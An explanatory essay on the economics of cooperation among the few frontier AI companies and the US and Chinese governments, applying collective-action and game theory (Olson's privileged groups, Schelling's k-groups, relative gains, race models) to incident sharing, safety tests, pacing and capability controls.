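# Whether the small number of frontier AI actors eases or hinders cooperation

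## The question and the actors at the AI frontier

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building them takes huge quantities of specialised chips and a great deal of money, so only a few companies can do it, nearly all of them in the United States or China. These companies and their governments are rivals, but they also share interests, since none of them gains if an AI system helps a terrorist make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Whether they can act together on those interests depends partly on how many of them there are, and theorists disagree about whether a small number makes cooperation easier or harder.

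### Why few actors should find it easier to agree, and why they may not

Political scientists who study cooperation between states have mostly held that it is easier with fewer players. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gave three reasons. First, with more players, it is harder to find out what everyone wants and to strike a deal that suits them all. Two governments found a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, but the many governments involved in 1914 faced a far harder problem. Second, it is more likely that at least one player is impatient, too weak at home to keep a bargain, or unable to tell whether the others are keeping theirs. Third, it is harder to punish only the cheat. If one of two partners cheats, the other can stop cooperating, and only the cheat suffers. In a group of twenty, a partner that stops cooperating also hurts the eighteen who did nothing wrong,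 and the whole arrangement may collapse.

A year earlier Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, had reached a similar view by way of collective goods. A collective good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide it. That creates an opening for the free rider, an actor that enjoys the good without paying its share of the cost. If everyone reasons this way, the group gets too little of the good or none, even when it is worth more to them than it costs. Keohane thought states could often escape this trap because so few of them matter in any given negotiation. The economic summits of the time had seven leaders round the table, each able to watch the others and respond to what they did. (The economist Mancur Olson, on whose work Keohane drew, had also pointed to "privileged" groups, in which at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone.)

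AI safety fits the description fairly well. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company that pays for safety measures bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. So on the standard theory, the frontier companies and states have a free-rider problem, and their small number should make it easier to solve.

Having fewer actors does not always make cooperation easier. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Yet Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, judged in 2026 that competition between the United States and China had brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill.

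In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer. Depending on the problem, the limit can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

A small example in the spirit of his model shows why. Suppose cooperating costs a country 10, and each country that cooperates gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 6. If three countries cooperate, each ends up with 18 − 10 = 8. If one quits, the other two still get 12 − 10 = 2 each, which is better than the zero they would get by giving up, so they continue. The quitter gets 12, more than the 8 it got by cooperating. Every country can foresee this, so the threat to stop cooperating deters nobody, and the three-country deal fails. If the benefit is 4 instead of 6, the deal holds. Each country then gets only 12 − 10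 = 2, but if one quits, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop. The quitter would get nothing, so no country quits.

By the same arithmetic, a benefit of just over a twentieth of a unit is enough to keep 200 countries cooperating, but each gains almost nothing. Barrett's gloomier finding is that worldwide cooperation of this kind holds only when there is little to gain from it. Negotiators can sometimes improve the odds by changing the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts trade with countries that stay out, which makes free riding expensive.

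The countries in Barrett's model are all alike and care only about the good they are producing. Frontier AI actors differ in strength, and they also want to be ahead of one another. When there are only two or three, a rival's progress is hard to ignore, and each actor knows that the others need its signature. Having fewer actors therefore makes a deal easier to negotiate and cheating easier to spot, but it may also hinder cooperation by sharpening the rivalry and giving each actor more power to hold out.

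### Counting the frontier actors

A frontier actor is a company able to build frontier AI, or a state with authority over such companies. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also counts three American "frontier champions" and contrasts them with a changing group of dozens in China. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and Meta are close behind the three leaders. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

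The gaps between leading developers' models can be small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March 2026 ratings, similar to chess ratings, from a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI (the earlier name of Grok's developer) with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481; Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. Under the usual chess formula, the 79 points between first and sixth mean that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 61 times in 100. These votes probably understate the gap on long and difficult tasks, where a casual judge can't easily tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

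The number of frontier AI actors depends on how the frontier is defined. If only the maker of the best model counts, there is one at a time, and it changes often. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single index of model capability, found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead lasted a little over three months. A company that leads today can therefore expect to be overtaken soon, which might make it more willing to accept common rules or more anxious to use its lead while it lasts.

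If the frontier includes every company within a year of the best model, it includes Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, so at its widest a one-year rule would have excluded China. More recent assessments differ. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lag of up to nine months and lists export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models among the causes. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Both could be true, since a few points on a test can represent many months of work. The lag in months is more useful for counting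 actors, and on either assessment the leading Chinese developers are within a year of the best model. That makes somewhere between six and a dozen companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reached a similar number by reasoning that the cost of computing power would let international governance concentrate on five to ten companies.

If frontier actors are instead defined by a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to do serious harm, their number grows as more developers reach that level. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of companies with a model scoring above 50 on the firm's intelligence index rose from two in early June to six, including Moonshot, by mid-July. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with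 suitable hardware can run and modify them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these open models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. An index of general ability is a rough guide to danger, and running a large model still takes serious equipment. But if a closed model reaches the fixed level and an open one follows a few months later, nobody can usefully count the actors any more.

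If we count states instead of companies, there are only two frontier actors, and they are very unequal. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate made up about a third of China's total. Including them would raise the share to roughly 7 or 8%. By either measure, China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models.

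A third possible unit is the owner of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them because they mostly rent their computing power. An agreement to limit data centres would therefore need different signatories from one to limit models, even if each had about half a dozen.

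### Companies bargain under governments

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The AI frontier has two games, and each affects the other. The companies compete and bargain among themselves, and above them the American and Chinese governments do the same.

Governments set the terms on which companies can cooperate. Barrett notes that firms can write a contract and have a court enforce it if the law allows them to cooperate, but may not even be able to negotiate openly if the law forbids it. Governments can also give companies a reason to cooperate. Belfield suggests that governments should let a company amass large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. Any deal among American companies also raises the worry that Chinese companies would carry on without them, and only governments can do much about that.

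Companies also influence governments, because a government can promise only what it can get its companies to do. Chatham House argues that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions about AI, and governments lack the computers, expertise and legal powers to check the companies' models themselves. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which is less than a major AI company spends in a week. Oye saw a similar difficulty in arms control. A government has to be able to change its policy to reward restraint and punish cheating, but arms suppliers tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a concession by the other side. AI companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake have similar reasons to resist.

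So "two states" somewhat understates the number of actors. Each government has many companies behind it, possibly dozens in China's case.

### Four things the actors might agree on

The least demanding agreement would be for developers to tell one another when a model behaves dangerously or an attacker misuses it. Two companies could start sharing these incident reports tomorrow and learn from each other, and each new member would add to what the others know. The obstacles are mainly embarrassment and secrecy. Chatham House observes that developers have commercial reasons to hide what their systems can do and security reasons not to reveal their weaknesses. Sharing is easier in a small group whose members trust one another.

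Common safety tests are more demanding. If every developer must pass the same tests before releasing a model, none falls behind by being careful, so each has more reason to join when its closest competitors do. But outside testers may need to examine the model itself, perhaps including its weights, and Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. Needing agreement from only two states does not help much if one of them objects to the central provision.

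Pacing means slowing the advance of frontier AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It is probably the hardest of the four, because a company or country that slows down gives an advantage to any that doesn't. When there are only a few close competitors, they at least know whom they have to persuade. But they also have the most to gain by breaking the deal, and one determined outsider near the frontier could make everyone else's restraint look like a mistake.

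Frontier actors can also cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from others, for instance by controlling who can buy advanced chips or by guarding the weights of a powerful model. Such agreements among suppliers have precedents. Oye describes CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the members of NATO restricted sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet Union. It could work only if every supplier took part, and a shared list of banned goods defined what counted as a breach. Having few suppliers makes this kind of agreement easier. Belfield reports that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But a single supplier can still undo the work of all the rest, and a company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back.

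These aims can also conflict. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety research advances capabilities too, so a company that shares its methods freely may be spreading capabilities it has agreed to keep from others.

Whether a small number of actors helps is therefore a question to ask of one agreement at a time. Five tests help to answer it:

1. Who gains by acting alone: would any actor, or any small group, come out ahead by paying for the good even if everyone else rode free?
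2. How rivalrous are the payoffs: to what extent does each actor count a rival's gain as its own loss?
3. Can the parties see a breach and answer it, soon enough and hard enough to make cheating a bad bet?
4. Who can block the agreement by refusing to join, and what could they demand in return for their consent?
5. Who must be inside for the agreement to work, and what should its members do about everyone else?

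## Find the smallest group that gains by acting without the rest

### Why Olson expected small groups to do better

A collective good is easiest to get when one member of the group wants it enough to provide it alone. Olson (1965) built his theory of groups on this point in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Suppose a good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member gets a fraction F of that value. If F × V is greater than C, that member gains by providing the good even if nobody else contributes, so the group will probably get at least some of it.

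It will usually get too little, though. Suppose four AI companies would all benefit from research into testing models for dangerous behaviour. The largest gets 40% of the benefit and the other three get 20% each. Each project costs 15 and is worth less than the one before, because the companies start with the most useful.

| Project | Worth to all four | Worth to the largest | Worth to each of the others | Cost |
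|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 24 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 15 |

The largest company pays for two projects and stops, since the third would cost it 15 and bring it only 12. The smaller companies pay for nothing. Any of them would have funded the first project if it had to, but the third is worth only 6 to each. So nobody funds the third project, although it is worth twice its cost to the four companies together. The largest company pays the full cost of the first two and gets 40% of the benefit. It gains 34 after costs, barely more than the 32 that each smaller company gets for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

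Olson sorted groups into three kinds. The four companies are a privileged group, because at least one of them gains enough to pay for the good alone. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for the others to notice when one of them doesn't pay. It may get the good, but only with some kind of agreement. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member pays, so nobody does without a separate reason, such as a fine for those who don't pay or a benefit reserved for those who do. Olson called these selective incentives. Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, points out that somebody has to pay for the incentives too, and everyone would rather somebody else did.

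There are so few companies at the AI frontier that what one does about safety makes a real difference to the rest, so they are not a latent group. They may be a privileged group for one good and an intermediate group for another.

Olson expected larger groups to do worse for three reasons. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, so it has less reason to contribute. A handful of members are also less likely to gain enough to make it worth providing the benefit themselves. And a large group is harder to organise. Some of his evidence came from committees. In one large bank, the groups that took action had 6.5 members on average and the others had 14. This is suggestive, but the bank's secretary said committees should be small when you expect action from them, so the bank may have kept those groups small because they had work to do. Making decisions is also a different problem from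 getting members to contribute.

Even a privileged group can fail if several members could each provide the collective good alone and each waits for another to do it. Olson doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever. But the best AI model seldom stays the best for more than a few months, so even a fairly short wait could be harmful at the frontier.

### What NATO's largest member paid

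Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tested the theory on NATO. Forces that deter an attack on one ally also help deter attacks on the others, so an alliance's defence is a collective good. Each country decides how much to spend based on what its allies spend. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for defence, but Big Atlantis values it more. Once Big Atlantis has bought all it wants, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought for itself, so it spends nothing.

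Small countries do spend something on defence. An ally that gets free protection is better off, and may spend part of what it saves on extra defence. But it still pays less than its share, so the theory predicts that larger economies will spend a larger percentage of their income on defence.

The figures for 1964 broadly agreed. The United States spent 9.0% of its national income on defence, Britain 7.0%, West Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The United States had 60% of the combined income of the 14 countries in the study and about 71% of their military spending. The rank correlation between a country's size and its burden was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation was statistically significant, and it held up when Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for income per head.

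This is decent evidence, but it depends heavily on individual countries. Without the United States, the correlation falls to 0.36, which could easily be chance with only 13 countries. Portugal fits the pattern worst, with the second-smallest economy and the second-heaviest burden, at 7.7%. But Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the money it spent on forces for that war counted as defence spending too. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73.

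The American figure has a similar problem, because much of the country's military spending served purposes outside Europe. RAND's *Burdensharing and Its Discontents*, which uses a broader index than spending as a share of GDP, concludes that the United States bears a disproportionate share of the cost of defending Europe and Asia, but a smaller one than people often suppose.

Portugal's war shows how a private benefit can lead an actor to contribute more to a collective good. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies that distrust one another may have larger combined forces than allies that don't, because each is also arming against the others. AI companies have private reasons to work on safety too. A developer whose models seldom go wrong may win customers and avoid lawsuits, and other people benefit as well. If developers compete to be trusted, a rivalrous industry might do more of this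 work than a friendly one. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would hit everyone, customers or not, than for a model that is reliable for them.

The largest member of an alliance could threaten to stop contributing until the others did their part, but Olson and Zeckhauser thought this threat was weak. The United States could hardly disarm to pressure its allies, since the Soviet Union might take advantage before they responded. It also had less to gain, because even a generous small ally could add only a little to the total. A leading AI developer that threatened to drop its own safeguards unless smaller rivals adopted them would be in much the same position.

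### From one provider to a group of k

If no single actor gains enough from a good to provide it alone, three or four together might. Schelling (1973) showed how to analyse this in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. His examples include professional ice hockey, where most players at the time went without helmets. One player had told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, but that he went without because the others did, and that they would all wear helmets if the league made them.

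Schelling studied choices in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if nobody did. He defined k as the smallest number of people who can cooperate and be better off than if nobody did, even when everyone else free rides. A group of this size is a k-group. Members of larger groups also gain, though free riders gain more than members do.

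The political theorist Russell Hardin later restated Olson's categories in terms of k. A group is privileged if k is 1, and intermediate if k is only a little more than 1. Neither definition depends on n, Schelling's symbol for the number of people in the whole group.

This mattered in a debate about whether international cooperation needs a single dominant state. In the early 1970s some scholars argued that free trade was a collective good, and that the world could count on it only while one state was powerful enough to gain from supplying it alone. This theory, called hegemonic stability theory, treats the world as a privileged group. In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal used simple models to show that the dominant state's decline might leave the world better off and distribute the gains more fairly. If k rises above one, a few large states may still be able to provide together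 what one used to provide alone. They may also provide more of it, because a single provider stops when it has enough for itself, as the largest company did in the table above. Gowa (1989) replied in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that such critics had overstated their case.

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it is the obvious candidate to provide AI safety alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might set and enforce safety standards mainly in its own interest, while keeping its technological lead, and still do the rest of the world some good. They also warn that great powers doing this without coordinating may speed up the race between them.

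A government may have more reason to act alone than a company. If an AI system caused a disaster, the company would count its own losses, while the government would have to count the harm to its whole population. So for the same safety measure, the smallest group that gains by acting without the rest could be one government, or three or four companies.

### Six developers and an agreement among four

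Suppose that six developers can each hold back in some way, perhaps by delaying a release. A developer that holds back loses 10, and every developer, including that one, gains 3 for each developer that holds back. The table shows how they fare compared with when nobody holds back.

| Developers that hold back | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
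| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

A developer that holds back alone loses 7, and three that hold back together lose 1 each. If four hold back, they gain 2 each, so the smallest group that gains, k, is 4. The other two developers free ride and get 12 each.

Each of the four would get 9 instead of 2 by leaving, if the other three continued their restraint. But those three would then lose 1 each, so they would end their restraint, as in the example based on Barrett's model. Each therefore does better by staying, provided that leaving would make the others stop. For that to happen, they would have to notice and respond, which is easier when the same choice comes up repeatedly.

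A fifth member would make the agreement more valuable but less stable. Each of the five would get 5, but one of them could leave and expect to get 12, because the remaining four would each still gain 2 and so have reason to continue. An agreement is most stable when it is only just large enough to be worthwhile, because if anyone left, the rest would no longer gain by continuing.

If all six developers held back, they would gain 48 between them. The agreement among four produces a total gain of only 32, and three-quarters of that goes to the two developers outside it.

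Schelling also asked whether those left outside could form a group of their own. Here they can't, because with four developers already holding back, the other two would go from 12 each to 8 each if they both held back too. The four could threaten to disband unless the others joined, but they would then lose their own gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the members of a k-group may also feel that the free riders are getting away with something. People sometimes turn down an arrangement that would benefit them because it benefits others more.

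Suppose one of the six values its own restraint at 12 instead of 3, perhaps because it has a reputation for caution to protect. It gains 2 by holding back alone, so k is 1 and the group is privileged. The other five gain 3 each without holding back, but the total gain is only 17, compared with 57 if all six held back. The cautious developer's restraint also doesn't make the others easier to recruit. They get 3 from it whether or not they join, so it still takes four of them, acting together, to make their own restraint worthwhile. Like the United States in NATO, the cautious developer has little to bargain with, since everyone knows it will hold back whatever they do.

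The example also shows why k matters more than the size of the whole group. If there were 60 developers and each act of restraint still gave every developer 3, k would still be 4. But if there were only six and each act of restraint gave every developer 1.7, five of them acting together would each give up 10 and get back 8.5, so all six would have to take part. A field of 60 developers could therefore be closer to a workable agreement than a field of six.

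### How the type of good changes k

In the example, every act of restraint counts equally and the benefits add up. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described goods that work differently, including "best-shot" goods, for which only the largest contribution matters, and "weakest-link" goods, for which only the smallest does.

Published safety research is close to being a best-shot good. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, and publishes it, every other developer can use it. Nobody gains much if five more make the same discovery. So k is 1 if any single actor values the result enough to pay for the work. A small number of actors is no great help here, and a larger number might even be better, since it would be more likely to include one with the money and the motive. (Most research also builds on other research, so contributions add up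 to some extent.)

Developers can share incident reports among themselves and leave out anyone who doesn't contribute. In the scheme that Blomquist and colleagues use, this makes the reports a club good, which members can share without using it up but can keep from outsiders. Developers can't benefit without contributing, so k can be as low as 2.

Pacing is mostly additive, because each developer that slows down takes some of the pressure off the others. But k, the size of the smallest group that gains by acting without the rest, may change as new developers arrive. Schelling compared different ways k can depend on the total number of actors. Shipowners who build a lighthouse together need enough members to spread the cost, so k stays the same however many other ships use the light. In a crowded harbour, k can rise with the number of boats. Suppose the harbour clogs up when more than 40 boats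 are out at once, and some owners agree to sail only a third of the time. With 100 boats, an agreement among 90 owners is enough, since 30 of their boats and the 10 outsiders' boats make 40. With 120 boats, all 120 owners have to join, so 20 extra boats raise k by 30.

Whether a coalition of AI companies gains by pacing its development seems to depend on how many companies remain outside it. Companies that are still racing create the pressure to hurry, and they may use the coalition's restraint to overtake its members. A coalition that is large enough today may therefore be too small after a few more companies reach the frontier.

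Avoiding a catastrophe may be a weakest-link good. If any one developer could release a system that does enormous harm, everyone's safety depends on the least careful one. Suppose each developer is careful with probability 0.95, independently of the others. With four developers, the probability that all are careful is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. With twenty, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. To get back to 0.81 with twenty developers, each would have to be careful with probability about 0.99.

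For this kind of good, k is the whole group. This removes the temptation to free ride, because a careless developer destroys the good it hoped to enjoy, but each developer needs confidence that the others will be careful too. Suppose that being careful lowers a developer's payoff by 10 and avoiding the catastrophe raises it by 18. With six developers, the probability that the other five are all careful is 0.77, so the expected benefit of being careful is 18 × 0.77, or about 13.9, which is more than 10. With twenty developers, the probability that the other nineteen are all careful is only 0.38. The expected benefit falls to 6.8, which is less than 10, so the developer may decide not to be careful.

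So a small number of actors helps most with weakest-link goods. The calculation is only a sketch, since care comes in degrees and good defences elsewhere might contain one developer's mistake. Developers may also fail together, for example if they all rely on the same flawed safety test. But the sketch suggests that strong developers have a selfish reason to help weak ones with safety. Free access to good methods makes care cheaper for the developer least inclined to pay for it.

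Keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands is another weakest-link problem, since a single supplier can undo the work of the rest. Everyone who could supply the chips or the weights therefore has to act together.

### Whether group size matters in itself

According to Oliver, many theorists have repeatedly argued that Olson's claim that larger groups do worse is either circular or wrong. It is circular if "large group" just means a group in which nobody notices a single contribution. Otherwise, she argues, larger groups can do better or worse, depending on whether extra members leave less of the good for everyone else. Theorists build in a disadvantage for large groups when they assume that members split a fixed benefit, and an advantage when they assume that the benefit grows with the number of contributors.

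This criticism holds for much of AI safety. A published method for testing models is worth as much to each developer when twenty use it as when six do. In Olson's formula, a new member lowers F, an existing member's fraction of the group's total benefit, but raises V, the total benefit, so F × V stays the same. His argument about shrinking shares therefore largely fails for safety research and for avoiding a catastrophe. It works better for goods that developers would have to divide. A shared team of expert testers would have less time for each company as more joined, and in a large group even slight dilution of this kind can make a good much harder to provide.

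Esteban and Ray raise a different objection in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). In their model, groups compete for a prize, such as a favourable government decision, and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Effort gets harder the more a person has already given, just as the fortieth hour of campaigning in a week is harder to spare than the first. A large group can therefore win by asking a little of many people, even if each does less than a member of a small group would.

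Whether larger groups are more likely to win depends on how fast the cost of effort rises. Let α be the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort increases by 1%. If α is greater than 1, larger groups are more likely to win even when the prize is money they have to split. If α is smaller, larger groups are still more likely to win when at least a share 1 − α of what each member gets is public within the group, meaning that extra members don't reduce it. When α is 0.5, for example, that share is half.

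The model is about rival groups fighting over a prize, so it applies more directly to a battle between AI companies and the public over a new law than to the companies' efforts to restrain themselves. It also assumes that the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, which is unlikely to be true of an AI safety agreement, since its members might have to pay lawyers and inspectors before it achieved anything. And a better chance of winning doesn't always leave each member better off, because members of larger groups end up with less when the prize is entirely private.

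But with pacing, too, a developer's losses can grow faster than the length of its delay. A month's delay might do a developer little harm, while a six-month delay could make it lose its place at the frontier. Six developers that each wait a month may therefore lose less in total than one that waits six months. This is a reason to ask many developers for a short delay instead of a few for a long one, even when a smaller group could manage alone.

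Researchers have also often found more collective action in larger groups, contrary to what Olson's argument suggests. One likely explanation is that a few people who care a great deal can provide some goods almost by themselves, and a larger group is more likely to contain them. The same could be true of AI developers. A larger field is more likely to include a developer that will pay for an important piece of safety research, but it is also more likely to include a reckless one.

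Olson's argument that larger groups are harder to organise holds up fairly well against these criticisms. Even if k is 4 whatever the size of the field, somebody has to decide which four developers act. There are 15 ways to choose four out of six, and 487,635 ways to choose four out of 60. Each developer would rather free ride, and the more developers there are, the easier it is for each to hope that others will step forward.

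## Test how far one actor's gain is another's loss

The examples so far treated each actor as caring only about its own gains and losses, but rivals also care about each other's. A company may turn down a deal that would benefit it because the deal would help its main competitor more, and a government may do the same with a military rival. This is the main reason having few actors can make cooperation harder.

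### Why relative gains matter most between two actors

Relative gains are what an actor gains compared with its rivals. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states have to care about them because no higher authority protects one state from another, and a partner strengthened by cooperation may later become an enemy. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) attributes to modern realism, Grieco's school of thought, the claim that fear of strengthening a future enemy frequently gets in the way of cooperation.

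Suppose a deal gives A 6 and B 4. B puts a weight r, between 0 and 1, on its gain minus the average gain of the other actors, and a weight 1 − r on its own gain. If A is the only other actor, B values the deal at (1 − r) × 4 + r × (4 − 6), or 4 − 6r. This is negative when r is more than 2/3, so B then refuses the deal even though it would gain 4.

A could rescue the deal by transferring 1 of its 6 to the other side. Each would then get 5 and value the deal at 5 − 5r, which is positive unless r is 1. If r is 1, no division works, because one side can only pull ahead if the other falls behind. Even when r is lower, much of what AI developers would bargain over, such as a few months' lead, is hard to divide.

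Concern for relative gains can also tempt actors to cheat when they otherwise would not. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 2. A developer that looks only at its own payoff will be careful as long as the other is, since 3 is more than 2. With weight r on relative gains, being careful alongside a careful rival is worth only 3 − 3r, while being careless is still worth 2, because the rival then gets nothing. Once r passes 1/3, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by being careless whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed with the realists that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, and considered them an important reason to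 treat world politics as a prisoner's dilemma.

Snidal also showed that the effect fades as the number of actors rises. If the first example also includes three actors who take no part in the deal and get nothing, the average gain of the actors other than B falls from 6 to 1.5, so B values the deal at 4 − 1.5r. That is never less than 2.5, so B always accepts. A is still 2 ahead of B, but B is now ahead of three others. Refusing is also riskier, because A might make the same deal with one of the three instead, leaving B with nothing while the others gain 2.5 on average.

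By this reasoning, two is the worst number of actors for cooperation, so an agreement between two states has worse prospects than one among six to a dozen companies.

Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' arguments. The result in the example depends heavily on B comparing itself with the average. If B compared itself only with A, it would value the deal at 4 − 6r however many others there were. If it gave A three-quarters of the weight and divided the rest equally among the other three, it would value the deal at 4 − 4.5r and refuse when r was more than 8/9. The leading AI developers probably watch one another much more closely than they watch the company in tenth place, and the same goes for the two leading states.

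Adding actors also dilutes rivalry less if they take sides. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. The games had at least four main actors, but these actors typically formed two blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. This evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from the reflections of the three people who led the games, and the games start from conditions that resemble a race.

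In 1991 another political scientist, Robert Powell, asked why states should care about relative gains at all. The states in his model care only about their own gains, but one that pulls ahead may later attack one that has fallen behind. If war would do little enough harm to be a real option, neither can safely let the other gain more, but if it would do too much harm, they can cooperate. Grieco called this model constructive but thought it left out other reasons states care about relative gains.

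Powell's idea suggests that we can judge how rivalrous an agreement is by asking what a rival could do with its gain. A company that learns from a competitor's incident report how to block a kind of misuse gets little it could use against that competitor. A company that keeps training larger models while others observe a pacing agreement may take their customers, and a government that did so might gain a military advantage. When frontier actors agree to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else, relative gains may even help cooperation, since each member stays ahead of the outsiders.

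### Adding rivalry to the agreement among six developers

In the earlier example of six developers, a developer that held back gave up 10 and each of the six gained 3, so four developers were enough for an agreement. Now suppose each restrained member also loses 2 for every outsider that keeps racing, perhaps because the outsider wins the member's customers or hires its researchers.

| Developers that hold back | Each of them gets, without rivalry | Each of them gets, with rivalry | Each of the others gets |
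|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −7 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | – |

Four members no longer gain, because the two outsiders take 4 from each of them. The smallest group that gains by acting without the rest rises from four to five, so two developers can now prevent an agreement by refusing, where before it took three. If each outsider took more than 5 from each member, even five members would lose, and an agreement would need all six.

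Less obviously, rivalry also makes the larger agreement more stable, even though five developers are harder to bring together than four. Without rivalry, one of the five members could leave and free ride on the other four. When the developers are rivals, the remaining four would lose 2 each, so they would give up, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 3.

This kind of rivalry grows with the number of developers. In a field of 60, if each outsider still takes 2 from each member, an agreement would need 27 members instead of four. Newcomers hurt here because each takes something from those who hold back, whereas in Snidal's argument they help by lowering the average with which an actor compares itself. For AI companies, the effect probably depends on whose customers the newcomers win. If they mostly take business from other companies that are still racing, an agreement's members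 lose little more than before.

### When the winner takes most of the prize

Rivalry is fiercest when whoever finishes first gets nearly everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this case as several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

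If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s and has a lead of Δ over the second team, the second team can win by choosing a safety just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore gains by cutting its safety whenever e × s is more than Δ. To remove that temptation, the leader must keep its own safety at or below Δ/e, so it can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety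 of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The more teams there are, the closer the top two are likely to be. When the maximum capability is 1, the average gap between them is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The formula that Bova and colleagues give for the average risk of disaster produces these figures:

| Teams | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
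| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

In this model, having fewer teams is safer if their enmity stays the same. But two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as five with an enmity of 0.5. If rivalry is sharper between two actors than among five, that could cancel out the safety advantage of having fewer.

*Racing to the precipice* adds that extra teams and enmity are especially dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill. Raising the maximum capability from 1 to 5 makes differences in skill matter more, and lowers the risk with two teams and an enmity of 1 from 67% to 19%.

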